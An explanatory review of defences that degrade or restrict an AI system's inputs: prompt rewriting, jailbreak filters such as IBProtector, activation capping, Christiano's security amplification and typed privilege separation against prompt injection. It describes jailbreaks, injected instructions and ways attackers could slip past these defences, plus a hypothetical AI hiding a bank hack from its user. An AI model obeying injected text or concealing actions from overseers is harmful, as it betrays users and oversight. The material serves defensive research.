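They tested this with Llama 2 70B on 200 trivia prompts that contained a hint from the user. In one, the user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and tentatively suggested Johnny Depp. The model agreed and invented a history of Depp in the band. When it first removed the hint from the prompt, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

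Overall accuracy was 62.8% with the hints, 80.3% after the model edited them out, and 82.0% on questions that never contained a hint. The editing recovered 17.5 of the 19.2 points lost. It also raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence about the same topic.

Some of the hints were right, and on those prompts the model did better with the hint left in than with no hint. Editing the prompts removed that advantage. If a model adopted every hint, deleting the hints would improve its accuracy only if users were right less than 82% of the time. The trivia test included wrong hints by design, so it can't show how often real users' hints would help.

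A rewrite can also delete a qualifier that changes the correct answer. Suppose a parent writes:

"My daughter weighs 12 kg and has a fever. I think she had paracetamol an hour ago, but I'm not sure. How much can I give her now?"

The second sentence has the same form as the trivia hints, so a model told to remove opinions might produce this:

"A girl weighs 12 kg and has a fever. How much paracetamol can she have now?"

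The correct answer to the rewritten question is a standard dose for her weight, but the correct answer to the original is to give none for now, because she may already have had a dose and doses have to be hours apart. The rewritten prompt looks complete, so the model has no reason to ask about earlier doses.

Running the model on both versions would show that the deletion mattered, but not which answer to trust. The two answers also differ in the Dogstar example, where the one based on the edited prompt is right. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe a variant that keeps the original prompt and adds the extracted text to it. This would preserve the parent's warning, but also any misleading hint.

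Later researchers looked for ways to filter a prompt without rewording it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that scores each passage by its influence on the model's answer. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes models that leave the text intact and mask their own attention to parts of it. The researchers switched off the models' thinking mode because, in early trials, the models failed to follow the procedure while thinking.

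Llama 2 is an old model now. Anyone considering this kind of editing should first measure how much irrelevant text sways the model they use, since the extra step adds delay and can lose information.

### Rewriting unfamiliar text for a frozen classifier

Rewriting inputs is easier for a classifier trained on one task, because its owners usually have its training data and can use it to show a rewriter what familiar text looks like. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) projected unfamiliar text onto the training distribution by giving a large language model some training examples and asking it to paraphrase the text as if it were one of them. The classifier then made predictions for the original and several rewrites, and the system averaged the probabilities.

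Suppose a classifier gives a comment a 45% chance of being toxic, and gives three rewrites of it 70%, 60% and 65%. The average of all four scores is 60%, so the system labels the comment toxic, though it would not have done so from the original's score alone.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on sentiment, toxicity and news topics, mainly with BERT, a small and fairly old language model that they had fine-tuned for each task. They compared it with simpler ways of altering text:

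| Alteration | Average change in accuracy on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|
| In-context rewriting | +4.5 points |
| Translation into German and back | +2.9 points |
| Inserting words | −0.3 points |
| Substituting words | −0.5 points |

Rewriting raised accuracy by 7.2 points on toxicity, 5.1 on sentiment and 1.2 on news, and average accuracy on familiar text did not fall. The small gain on news is surprising, because the unfamiliar news texts were ordinary news items restyled as social media posts, so only their style needed correcting.

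Rewriting takes several calls to a large language model per text, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only when the classifier was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. A prediction of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and one of 60% to 40% has 0.97 bits. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the system would accept the first prediction and rewrite the text that produced the second. Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples of familiar text but not of unfamiliar text. The rule reduced the number of rewrites by about 58% and still improved accuracy. However, it doesn't correct confident mistakes, and a classifier that relies on a shortcut may be very confident when the shortcut fails.

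Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tried in-context rewriting with larger models and got mixed results. These are the F1 scores on 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases:

| Model | Reviews, original | Reviews, rewritten | Diagnoses, original | Diagnoses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.3 | 76.7 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
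| Llama 2 13B | 80.9 | 81.7 | 21.6 | 19.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.6 | 87.1 | 32.0 | 39.0 |

Yang and colleagues assumed that both datasets were unfamiliar to all three models. If the reviews were familiar, rewriting them would have corrected little and could still have done damage.

They also noticed that the rewriter often gave a more neutral or positive tone to sentences that weren't explicitly negative. "The battery is fine, I suppose" might become "The battery works well", which changes the answer if the task is to judge the reviewer's mood. In their prompt, O'Brien and colleagues even allowed the rewriter to change details if necessary. A simple check is to have people label a sample of texts before and after rewriting and count how often the correct label changes.

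As with image editing, it may be simpler to replace the classifier, here by asking the large language model for the label directly. Rewriting makes more sense when the classifier has to stay, for example because a regulator has approved it.

### Compressing a prompt to the request inside it

Some people write unusual prompts to get past a model's safety training. A model may refuse a familiar harmful request when it appears alone but comply when it is surrounded by distracting text, because the combination is unfamiliar. Removing the surrounding text can therefore restore the refusal.

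Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, describe IBProtector, a small language model that gives each token t a probability πₜ of being kept. The system replaces the other tokens with full stops and passes the result to the frozen target model. Training adapts the bottleneck objective. It rewards keeping whatever leads the target model to the desired response, which is a refusal for harmful requests and a normal answer for harmless ones. It also charges a penalty for each token:

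πₜ log(πₜ / r) + (1 − πₜ) log((1 − πₜ) / (1 − r))

With r at its default of 0.5, the penalty is zero for a token the system keeps with 50% probability, 0.53 bits at 90% or 10%, and one bit when the choice is certain. A definite choice is therefore worthwhile only for tokens that affect the response. A further term penalizes keeping isolated scraps of text.

These are the results for two kinds of attack and for harmless trivia questions:

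| Measure | Vicuna 13B | With IBProtector | Llama 2 7B | With IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reword the request succeed | 87.5% | 19.2% | 67.5% | 16.7% |
| Attacks that add a string of odd tokens succeed | 82.5% | 1.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Harmless questions that get an answer | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 97.0% |

The last row measures how often the model answered rather than refused, so it doesn't show whether missing words made the answers wrong. When Liu and colleagues made the system keep fewer tokens, the target model sometimes replied that the request was unclear. They also warn that text with many full stops may itself be out of distribution for a model that the system wasn't trained with. The defence was much weaker against attackers who could keep revising a prompt in response to it, and 52% of such attacks on Vicuna succeeded.

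*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids losing information by leaving the user's prompt intact. A small model predicts which words express the real request, and the system adds those words to the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's message. The target model therefore receives both versions. Across three models and four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 35% to 1%. The method added an average of 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt.

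GPT-4's average score on four sets of exam questions rose from 69.7% to 72.0% with the defence, and GPT-4 refused none of the questions. Most of the gain came from maths problems, where restating the question may have helped. A different defence, which makes random changes to several copies of the prompt, lowered the average to 58.0%.

Exam questions are unlikely to test cases where the context makes a request legitimate. Suppose a pharmacist asks which dose of a drug is dangerous in order to write a warning label. If the system extracts only the question about the dose, the request looks more suspicious than it is. The target model still has the full prompt and may respond correctly, but IBProtector could remove the pharmacist's explanation from what the target model reads.

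Stricter filters can stop more attacks, but they can also make a model much less useful. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports tests on AI agents that could encounter hidden instructions in the material they processed. One filter stopped all 180 attacks on an agent based on GLM-4.5-Air but reduced its usefulness on harmless tasks by 42%. Some filters flagged so much that they deleted every harmless web page in the test.

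### Fitting a long text into familiar positions

A text can also be unfamiliar because of its length. Many language models represent a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through angles proportional to that position. If training texts had at most L₀ tokens, a longer text of L tokens has positions the model has never encountered.

*Position interpolation* squeezes them back into the familiar range:

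new position = old position × L₀ / L

Two groups independently introduced position interpolation in 2023, according to *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025). If a model trained on 4,096 tokens receives 16,384, the method divides every position by four. Token 16,000 gets position 4,000, which is within the range the model was trained on, but neighbouring tokens are now 0.25 apart instead of 1. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) says the method "uniformly compresses local resolution", which means the model loses some of its ability to tell exactly where nearby words are relative to each other.

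A later method called YaRN reduces this drawback by leaving the fast-rotating pairs alone, compressing the slow ones and partly compressing those in between. A pair that turns by one radian per token completes a circle in about six tokens, so a longer text brings no new angles. A pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token reaches only 0.41 radians in 4,096 tokens but 1.64 in 16,384. YaRN also rescales the attention scores, because attention tends to spread out differently over a longer text. It needs about 2.5 times fewer training steps than position interpolation for a similar extension, according to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026).

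Rescaling alone may make a long text look familiar to the model without making the model able to use it. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compares YaRN, without further training, to cutting off the part of the text that doesn't fit. Both kept perplexity low, but neither let the model retrieve information placed far from the question, so low perplexity was a poor test of whether the model could use the whole text. The paper traces YaRN's failure to its distortion of the slow rotations in the positional encoding, which the model uses most for matching meaning over long distances.

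Developers now usually combine rescaling with training on long texts. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3, for example, used YaRN and two other techniques, and trained on a mix in which 75% of the data were long. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that randomizing positions during training raised the average score at lengths beyond those seen in training from 59.3 to 72.7 in one comparison and from 38.2 to 43.8 in another.

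Other methods coarsen only the distant text. SelfExtend keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and gives each block of distant tokens a single shared position. *Learning When to Attend* (2026) compares it with L2A, a method in which the model learns when to consult distant text. These are the scores of Qwen3 8B on a test of recalling facts from texts of different lengths, in thousands of tokens:

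| Method | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.4 | 64.5 | 19.4 | 3.4 |
| SelfExtend | 85.1 | 52.1 | 33.9 | 21.7 |
| L2A | 95.9 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 47.1 |

SelfExtend helped a great deal on the longest texts but lowered the score at 32,000 tokens, a length the base model could still handle. This suggests coarsening positions only as much as the text requires. *Jet-Long* (2026) describes a method that leaves positions unchanged up to the trained length and, beyond it, uses the smallest blocks that keep distant positions within the trained range. A text three times the trained length would need blocks of about three tokens. LongRoPE, another successor to position interpolation, has a separate setting for short texts to restore the performance lost with its long-text setting.

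### Keeping one part of the internal state in its usual range

A model's behaviour can drift during a conversation even if each message is ordinary. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, traced this drift inside three open-weight models. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged its internal activations. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction, v, the Assistant Axis.

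In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end of this axis when they helped with coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. Models that had moved away were more likely to comply with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its intended character.

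*Activation capping* limits this movement. At selected layers, it changes the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 5 and the component is 3, the rule adds 2v to raise the component to 5. If the component is 7, the rule changes nothing. This is similar to projection, but it acts on the model's internal state and alters only one component, so what the user wrote can still influence the answer through all the others.

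Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 responses, some in the model's normal character and some in other roles. They capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Because τ was close to the average for normal replies, many of those replies presumably fell below it and received a small push too.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character who would answer it. Before capping, between 65% and 89% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. A summary by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. If 80% of prompts succeed and capping prevents 60%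 of those, 32% still get through.

Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same prompts and tests they used for evaluation, so the reported balance between safety and capability may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed several longer conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's delusion that they had awakened an AI's consciousness, and the capped version responded with appropriate caution.

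The four capability tests didn't include coding or tool use, which other ways of steering a model's activations have harmed. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that several kinds of steering lowered scores on both, barely affected general knowledge and maths, and raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that a steering setting can pass the benchmarks chosen to protect a model's abilities and still damage other abilities. Another reason to test coding separately is that *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long sessions with coding agents, although Lu and colleagues saw little in their shorter coding conversations.

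Capping could also make a model worse at fiction. Requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end, and a novelist who wants a bitter, unreliable narrator is asking the model to move that way. None of the four tests measured whether a capped model can still write such a narrator.

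## Restricting inputs to a small fixed set

A language model that rewrites a prompt can still pass on a strange or manipulative sentence, because it can output any text. A stricter approach fixes in advance what the decision-maker can receive. The permitted inputs may be few enough for people to check every one, or of a kind that can't express an instruction, such as a number or a choice from a list. If the set is small enough, developers can train and test the decision-maker on every input, so none has to be unfamiliar.

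### Splitting a question so that nobody reads all of it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the small-set version as part of a plan called *iterated distillation and amplification*. An overseer, at first a human, answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to AI assistants. A new model learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats with better assistants.

Christiano's concern was that some inputs might corrupt the overseer. He calls a message an *attack* if it makes an overseer stop cooperating honestly with the user. If one copy in a million misbehaves by chance, a large group can make up for it. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will also persuade ten copies that read the same argument. *Security amplification* means combining many copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The argument for it goes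 as follows:

1. Give every question a measure of complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and k₀ the complexity below which questions can't be split any further.
2. Assume that k₀ is less than k_A, so that every question too simple to split is safe.
3. Split any question with a complexity of k_A or more until all its parts are below k_A. Each copy handles one part and never reads the whole.
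4. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one copy.
5. Build a group whose members are themselves groups, and repeat until any remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find.

In one of Christiano's examples, an agent fails whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each copy of the agent reads a single word and answers questions about it, the group can work out what a sentence means without any copy reading the phrase. A copy might still produce the phrase by accident when it reports to another. Christiano suggests varying the wording at random, which also makes it harder for an attacker to force a particular phrase.

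Misleading arguments are harder to handle because the group must eventually judge whether the argument is sound. One copy could consider whether a conclusion follows from two premises while knowing only an abstract description of each. Christiano accepted that an argument might stay convincing however abstractly the copies examined it, in which case further splitting wouldn't help, but he had trouble thinking of a bad argument like this.

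### When a part is simpler than the whole

Step 3 works only if the parts are simpler than the question they come from. Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability of getting Q from an imagined procedure that picks questions at random. With logarithms to base 2, a question with a probability of one in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the procedure picks a question and then takes one of the N parts that come up in answering it. A part Q′ therefore has a probability of at least

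μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that has Q′ as a part. For example, "When did this event happen?" is a part of "Was this event a cause of the Great Depression?" and also of "Was this event a consequence of the Spanish flu?" The more questions share a part, the more probable the part is, and the lower its complexity.

If N is 16, the part is certain to be simpler than the original question when the original makes up less than 1/32 of the total probability of the questions that share the part. Someone who reads only the part then has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original, so the split has discarded at least five bits. If 64 equally probable originals share the part, it is at least one bit simpler than each of them. If only two share it, then under the formula, the part could be up to four bits more complex.

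A part can also be simpler without meeting this condition, because the procedure has other ways of producing short, common questions. Christiano wrote that "there's no way" this was the right definition of complexity, and he expected someone to find a better one. The argument is therefore a sketch of how a proof might go.

### How many inputs people could check

A person who checks one question every 30 seconds during working hours gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people can check two million. Christiano guessed that testers who looked for likely attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so ten people could do the equivalent of 20 million to 2 billion random checks a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where in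 between attacks would start to appear. These numbers are intuitions, not the results of a search.

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day to study as much of the input as possible. A *low-bandwidth overseer* receives only inputs from a finite set, though it can pass other material along without looking at it. Saunders estimated roughly how much fits into sets of the two sizes:

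| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 levels | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row implies that each word is, on average, a choice among about six equally likely words, which is optimistic for varied text. At a perplexity of 20, the limits would be about 6 and 23 tokens.

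With a finite set, developers could record the overseer's response to every input and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. At 30 seconds per entry, 500 people could fill in a table with 10⁸ entries in a year, but a table with 10³⁰ entries would be too large for people to fill in.

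Even if every entry in the table is harmless, the entries may be harmful in combination. For example, an overseer might split "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Saunders warns that the resulting action would be optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which could be wrong. A system that pursued those values single-mindedly might resist correction. Christiano later suggested asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, because a good answer would account for the benefit of learning more about them. He also said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to keep the user in control.

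### Skills that need the whole input

People can do many things they can't explain in steps, and the programmer Wei Dai gave translation as an example. A translator who has learned from thousands of sentences may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. The French word "avocat" means either lawyer or avocado. A group whose members each read one word could choose the right meaning by asking whether a nearby word means "ripe", but someone would first have to write down that rule and a great many others.

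Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to split tasks anyway. After enough rounds, he wrote, the overseer might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. The group could still learn to use outside sources, including human translators. Outside sources can be wrong or malicious, so this would bring back part of the original danger, but Christiano thought it might at least separate that danger from the problem of training the agent.

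In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) argues that understanding a request and being helpful depend on the same sort of tacit knowledge. An overseer that receives only fragments would interpret requests too literally and fail to notice when they were ambiguous. Learning these skills from outside experts would be difficult because small pieces of a problem wouldn't draw out what the experts know, and large pieces could corrupt them as easily as the overseer.

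In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that even a limited system could probably avoid, and thought it would be much worse if the AI hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. He wanted the plan to reliably rule out such deliberate evasion, and thought ordinary competence would keep other mistakes small enough to fix. The two disagree mainly about how much an overseer has to understand to tell that it is taking control away from the user. Another participant suggested that a heavily restricted overseer might have good intentions but too little competence, while a less restricted one might be competent but lack good intentions, and wasn't sure whether any level of restriction would avoid both problems.

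Christiano was more confident about recognising images, and Saunders quotes his evidence for this. In a game that Christiano had played three times, two debaters disagreed about what an image showed. One might claim that it was a cat because it had pointy ears, and defend that by describing two lines that met at an angle. If they ended up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge could look at it. Christiano found that the honest debater could win quite easily, and inferred that a group could classify an image by following the same steps in reverse. The game shows that small steps can justify a correct answer. It is weaker evidence that people who each see a few pixels could find the answer, because the debaters had seen the whole image.

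By early 2019, Christiano had concluded that splitting inputs in this way could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible. Later that year, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in an online discussion that AI systems built with a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be as capable as others. He preferred to look for a way to filter out dangerous inputs.

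### Letting through only numbers and choices

AI agents read emails, product reviews and bug reports written by strangers. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in this material, hoping the agent will follow it. One defence is *privilege separation*, which splits the agent into a *quarantined* model that reads the untrusted material but can't take any actions, and a *privileged* model that takes the actions but never reads the material.

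In earlier designs, the privileged model couldn't read anything the quarantined model wrote. It could only pass the output along, for example by displaying an email summary on the user's screen. This is enough for summarising email, but not for tasks where the next action depends on what the email says.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow the quarantined model to pass on four types of data: whole numbers, decimals, true or false, and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. They built three agents this way:

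- *Shopping.* The quarantined model gives each product review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews.
- *Scheduling.* The quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns the proposed meeting times, chosen from a fixed list of slots. It puts the description of the meeting in a sealed package.
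- *Fixing bugs.* The quarantined model reads a bug report and explores the code. It returns a bug category, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious regions in the code. A planner that hasn't read the report drafts three plans, and a quarantined judge returns the number of the best one.

Jacob and colleagues compared agents with restricted inputs to ordinary agents that read everything. They measured task success without any attack, then injected instructions into the inputs and counted how often the attack succeeded.

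| Agent | Task success, ordinary | Task success, typed data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks were fixed messages, so blocking all of them would be weak evidence of security if the defence worked by recognising attacks. None of the attacker's text reaches the model that acts, which is a better reason for confidence.

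The scheduling agent lost nothing because it needs only a time from an email. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. For example, if a report explains that dates before 1970 should be printed with a minus sign, the category and line numbers show where the problem is but not what the program should do instead.

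Choosing the fields can take a lot of work. Jacob and colleagues settled on a design for this agent only after considerable testing on bugs they had set aside for development.

### Counting the bits in a typed answer

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits. A review with two such scores has 121 possible combinations, few enough to test every one.

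The bug-fixing agent passes on far more. Suppose the code has 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, and the quarantined model reports a single suspicious region:

| Field | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | 52 | 5.7 |
| Size of the fix | 3 | 1.6 |
| File | 4,096 | 12 |
| Role of the region | 8 | 3 |
| First line | 1,024 | 10 |
| Last line | 1,024 | 10 |
| Total | about 5 trillion combinations | 42.3 |

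Each further region adds 35 bits. With three regions the total is about 112 bits, more than the 100 bits that correspond to 10³⁰ inputs. This would be unsafe by Christiano's standard, since nobody could check all the combinations. The defence relies instead on the privileged model treating each value as what it is supposed to be, such as a line number.

An integer can represent an instruction if its range isn't limited and the model decodes it, although Jacob and colleagues say it can't. In a standard encoding, eight letters take up 64 bits, so a large enough integer can encode a sentence. A long list of small numbers can too, which is why the researchers recommend a low limit on the length of lists. Giving each number a narrow range is an equally easy precaution.

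### Hiding untrusted text on web pages

Web agents have a further problem, because a single page may contain both the buttons they need and comments from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides the strangers' content by default. The website's owner labels the parts of the page that can contain it, and software replaces each part with a placeholder such as "id: merchant-name:3" before the agent receives the page. The agent can still tell from the placeholder what kind of content was redacted.

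If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer as yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list. The agent can decide what to ask as it works, whereas the designers of the bug-fixing agent had to choose the fields in advance. It can ask at most five questions about each hidden part and offer at most ten options per question. Five such choices have 100,000 possible combinations, or 16.6 bits, which is enough to spell about three letters. Numbers and dates can carry more. The limit applies to each hidden part separately, so the total grows with the number of parts the agent asks about.

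Nikolić and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Half of the tasks required information from hidden parts of the pages. On both halves, the agents did about as well as they did without masking, so the placeholders don't seem to have confused them. The median cost per task rose by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the pages were less cluttered.

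They also used 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The agents still completed most of them. They declared four kinds unsolvable, all of which needed free text from a hidden part:

- changing the title of a project's website in its code
- finding the email address or another detail of the person who had contributed most to a branch of the code
- naming the person who had contributed most to a project
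- listing the top three contributors to a project

To deal with such cases, Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model answer in free text if the user approved the answer first. This restored success to its level without masking, but it also makes security depend on the user, who might approve a malicious answer after approving many harmless ones.

The security test used Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 attacks from an existing benchmark, WASP. The researchers had to strengthen the attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. Their goals included making the agent delete a project or give an outsider access. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. When the researchers left only the hidden part containing the attack unlabelled, 6% succeeded. With so few attacks, that can't be distinguished from the 8% for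 a warning.

The guarantee therefore depends on complete labels. For the sites that the researchers labelled by hand, 15 to 30 rules per site were enough. They also had a language model write rules from a copy of each page with all the text removed, so that no attack could influence the model. Its rules covered every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Automatic labels make masking possible on more sites, but an attacker could look for elements they miss.

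### False answers of the right type

An attacker who can't send the agent instructions may still be able to deceive it. The quarantined model reads the attacker's text, which could persuade it to give a false answer, and the type check can't detect a false "yes". Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and treat misinformation as a separate problem from prompt injection.

Nikolić and colleagues looked for ways to exploit this on GitLab, assuming an attacker with full control over the quarantined model's answers. In one example, the user tells the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it goes down the list and uses the quarantined model to check whether each one is "dotfiles". If the attacker's project comes first and the quarantined model wrongly returns yes, the agent invites Marko to that project. In another example, the user wants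 to add stefan01 to a project, and an attacker has registered the name stefan_i_am_the_right_person. In both cases, the attacker has to guess the user's task in advance and influence the quarantined model using only a short name. Most of the other weaknesses they found would only delay the agent or make it abandon the task.

A single wrong bit can cause these mistakes, so a low bit count doesn't limit the damage. If the agent makes a payment whenever the answer to one question is yes, an attacker who controls that answer can decide whether the payment is made.

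A larger set of fields gives an attacker more ways to mislead the privileged model. Suppose a false bug report leads the quarantined model to select "improper permissions" and point to the lines that check passwords. The privileged model might then weaken the check to fix a bug that doesn't exist, even though it received no instruction to do so. Jacob and colleagues describe the resulting code changes as safe because the inputs contain no injected instruction, but someone would still have to review them for this kind of mistake.

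Having the quarantined model handle each item separately makes such attacks harder. If it reads each review in a fresh session, an instruction hidden in one review can't affect the scores of the others. Taking the median also limits the effect of a single false score. With scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, adding a false 10 raises the median from 3 to 3.5 and the average from 4.2 to 5.2. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still choose the result.

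When the agent has to pick one item from a list, Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every item and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. In the example with Marko, both the real "dotfiles" and the attacker's project would get a yes, and the agent could stop and ask the user. This wouldn't work if the attacker's project were the only one on the list, or if the quarantined model failed to recognise the real one. Payments, deletions and changes to who has access are safer if the user sees the original text, which the agent never receives, before confirming the action.

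## Proving that the answer cannot change

If the permitted inputs form a small enough set, people can check every one. Ordinary texts and images have far too many possible versions for that, but it is sometimes possible to prove something narrower about one input at a time. A *certificate* is a proof that the output cannot change for any input within a stated set of alterations. For a system f, an input x and a set of alterations B(x), it guarantees that

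f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x)

B(x) might contain every version of a sentence with at most one typo per word, or every version of an image with at most eight changed pixels. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the system works. Testing the system with attacks can't establish this guarantee, because the tests may miss a damaging typo.

Degrading the input makes such proofs possible because an original and its altered version can have the same degraded form, and a model that receives only that form must give both the same answer. Merging words that share typos often makes all the versions of a sentence identical. For other alterations, developers can hide random parts of the input or add random noise, repeat this many times, and take a vote among the model's answers.

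### Merging words that share a typo

The misspelling "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", and a spelling corrector has to guess which. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids the guess by giving both words the same code. It assumes an attacker can make one change to every word, by inserting, deleting or substituting a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters must stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has about 432 million possible versions under these rules.

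They illustrate the choice of groups with five words:

| Grouping | Are "at" and "about" distinguishable? | Words whose code a typo can change |
|---|---|---|
| All five words together | No | None |
| "at" with "aunt", "about" with "abrupt", and "abet" in one of these groups | Yes | "abet" |
| Every word alone | Yes | "aunt", "abet" and "abrupt" |

"At" and "about" have no typo in common, but a chain of shared typos connects them through other words, so complete stability requires putting them in the same group. The middle grouping breaks the chain at "abet", which is rare. When a typo could come from several words, the system gives it the code of the most frequent one. For example, "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", so it gets the code for "at".

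Stability and fidelity each have a formula. For a grouping C,

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) |B(w)|

where ρ(w) is how often the word w occurs and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. The best possible value is −1, when every word has one code. If "abet" made up 1% of a text and could receive two codes, while every other word had one, the value would be −1.01.

Fidelity is

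Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here v(w) is a list of numbers with a 1 in the position for w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the average of these lists over the words in w's group, weighted by frequency. In a language with only two words, the penalty for merging them is 0.5 if they are equally common but 0.18 if one makes up 90% of the text. The penalty for merging a rare word with a common one is small because the model can treat their shared code as the common word and will usually be right.

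The system looks for the grouping that maximises

γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

The algorithm starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that raise the total most when combined, until no merger raises it. At γ = 0, only stability counts, and at γ = 1, every word stays in its own group. Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3 and the 100,000 most frequent words. Each group's code is its most common member, so an encoded sentence still consists mostly of ordinary words. They then fine-tuned BERT on encoded sentences.

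### Checking every typo exactly

The number of possible encoded forms of a sentence is the product of the number of possible codes for each word. If eight words in a ten-word review have one possible code each and the other two have two each, the review has only four encoded forms, however many typos are possible. Running the classifier on all four shows whether any typo can change the answer.

The movie reviews in one test had an average of 10⁹⁷ possible versions each, but for 66% of the reviews, every version had the same encoded form. The same was true of 25% of the inputs in a task about whether one text follows from another. Jones and colleagues counted an input as a failure if it had more than 10,000 encoded forms, which happened for about one test example in 11,000.

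These are the average accuracies over six language tasks:

| System | No typos | Worst typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT, trained on examples with typos | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Most stable encoding and BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
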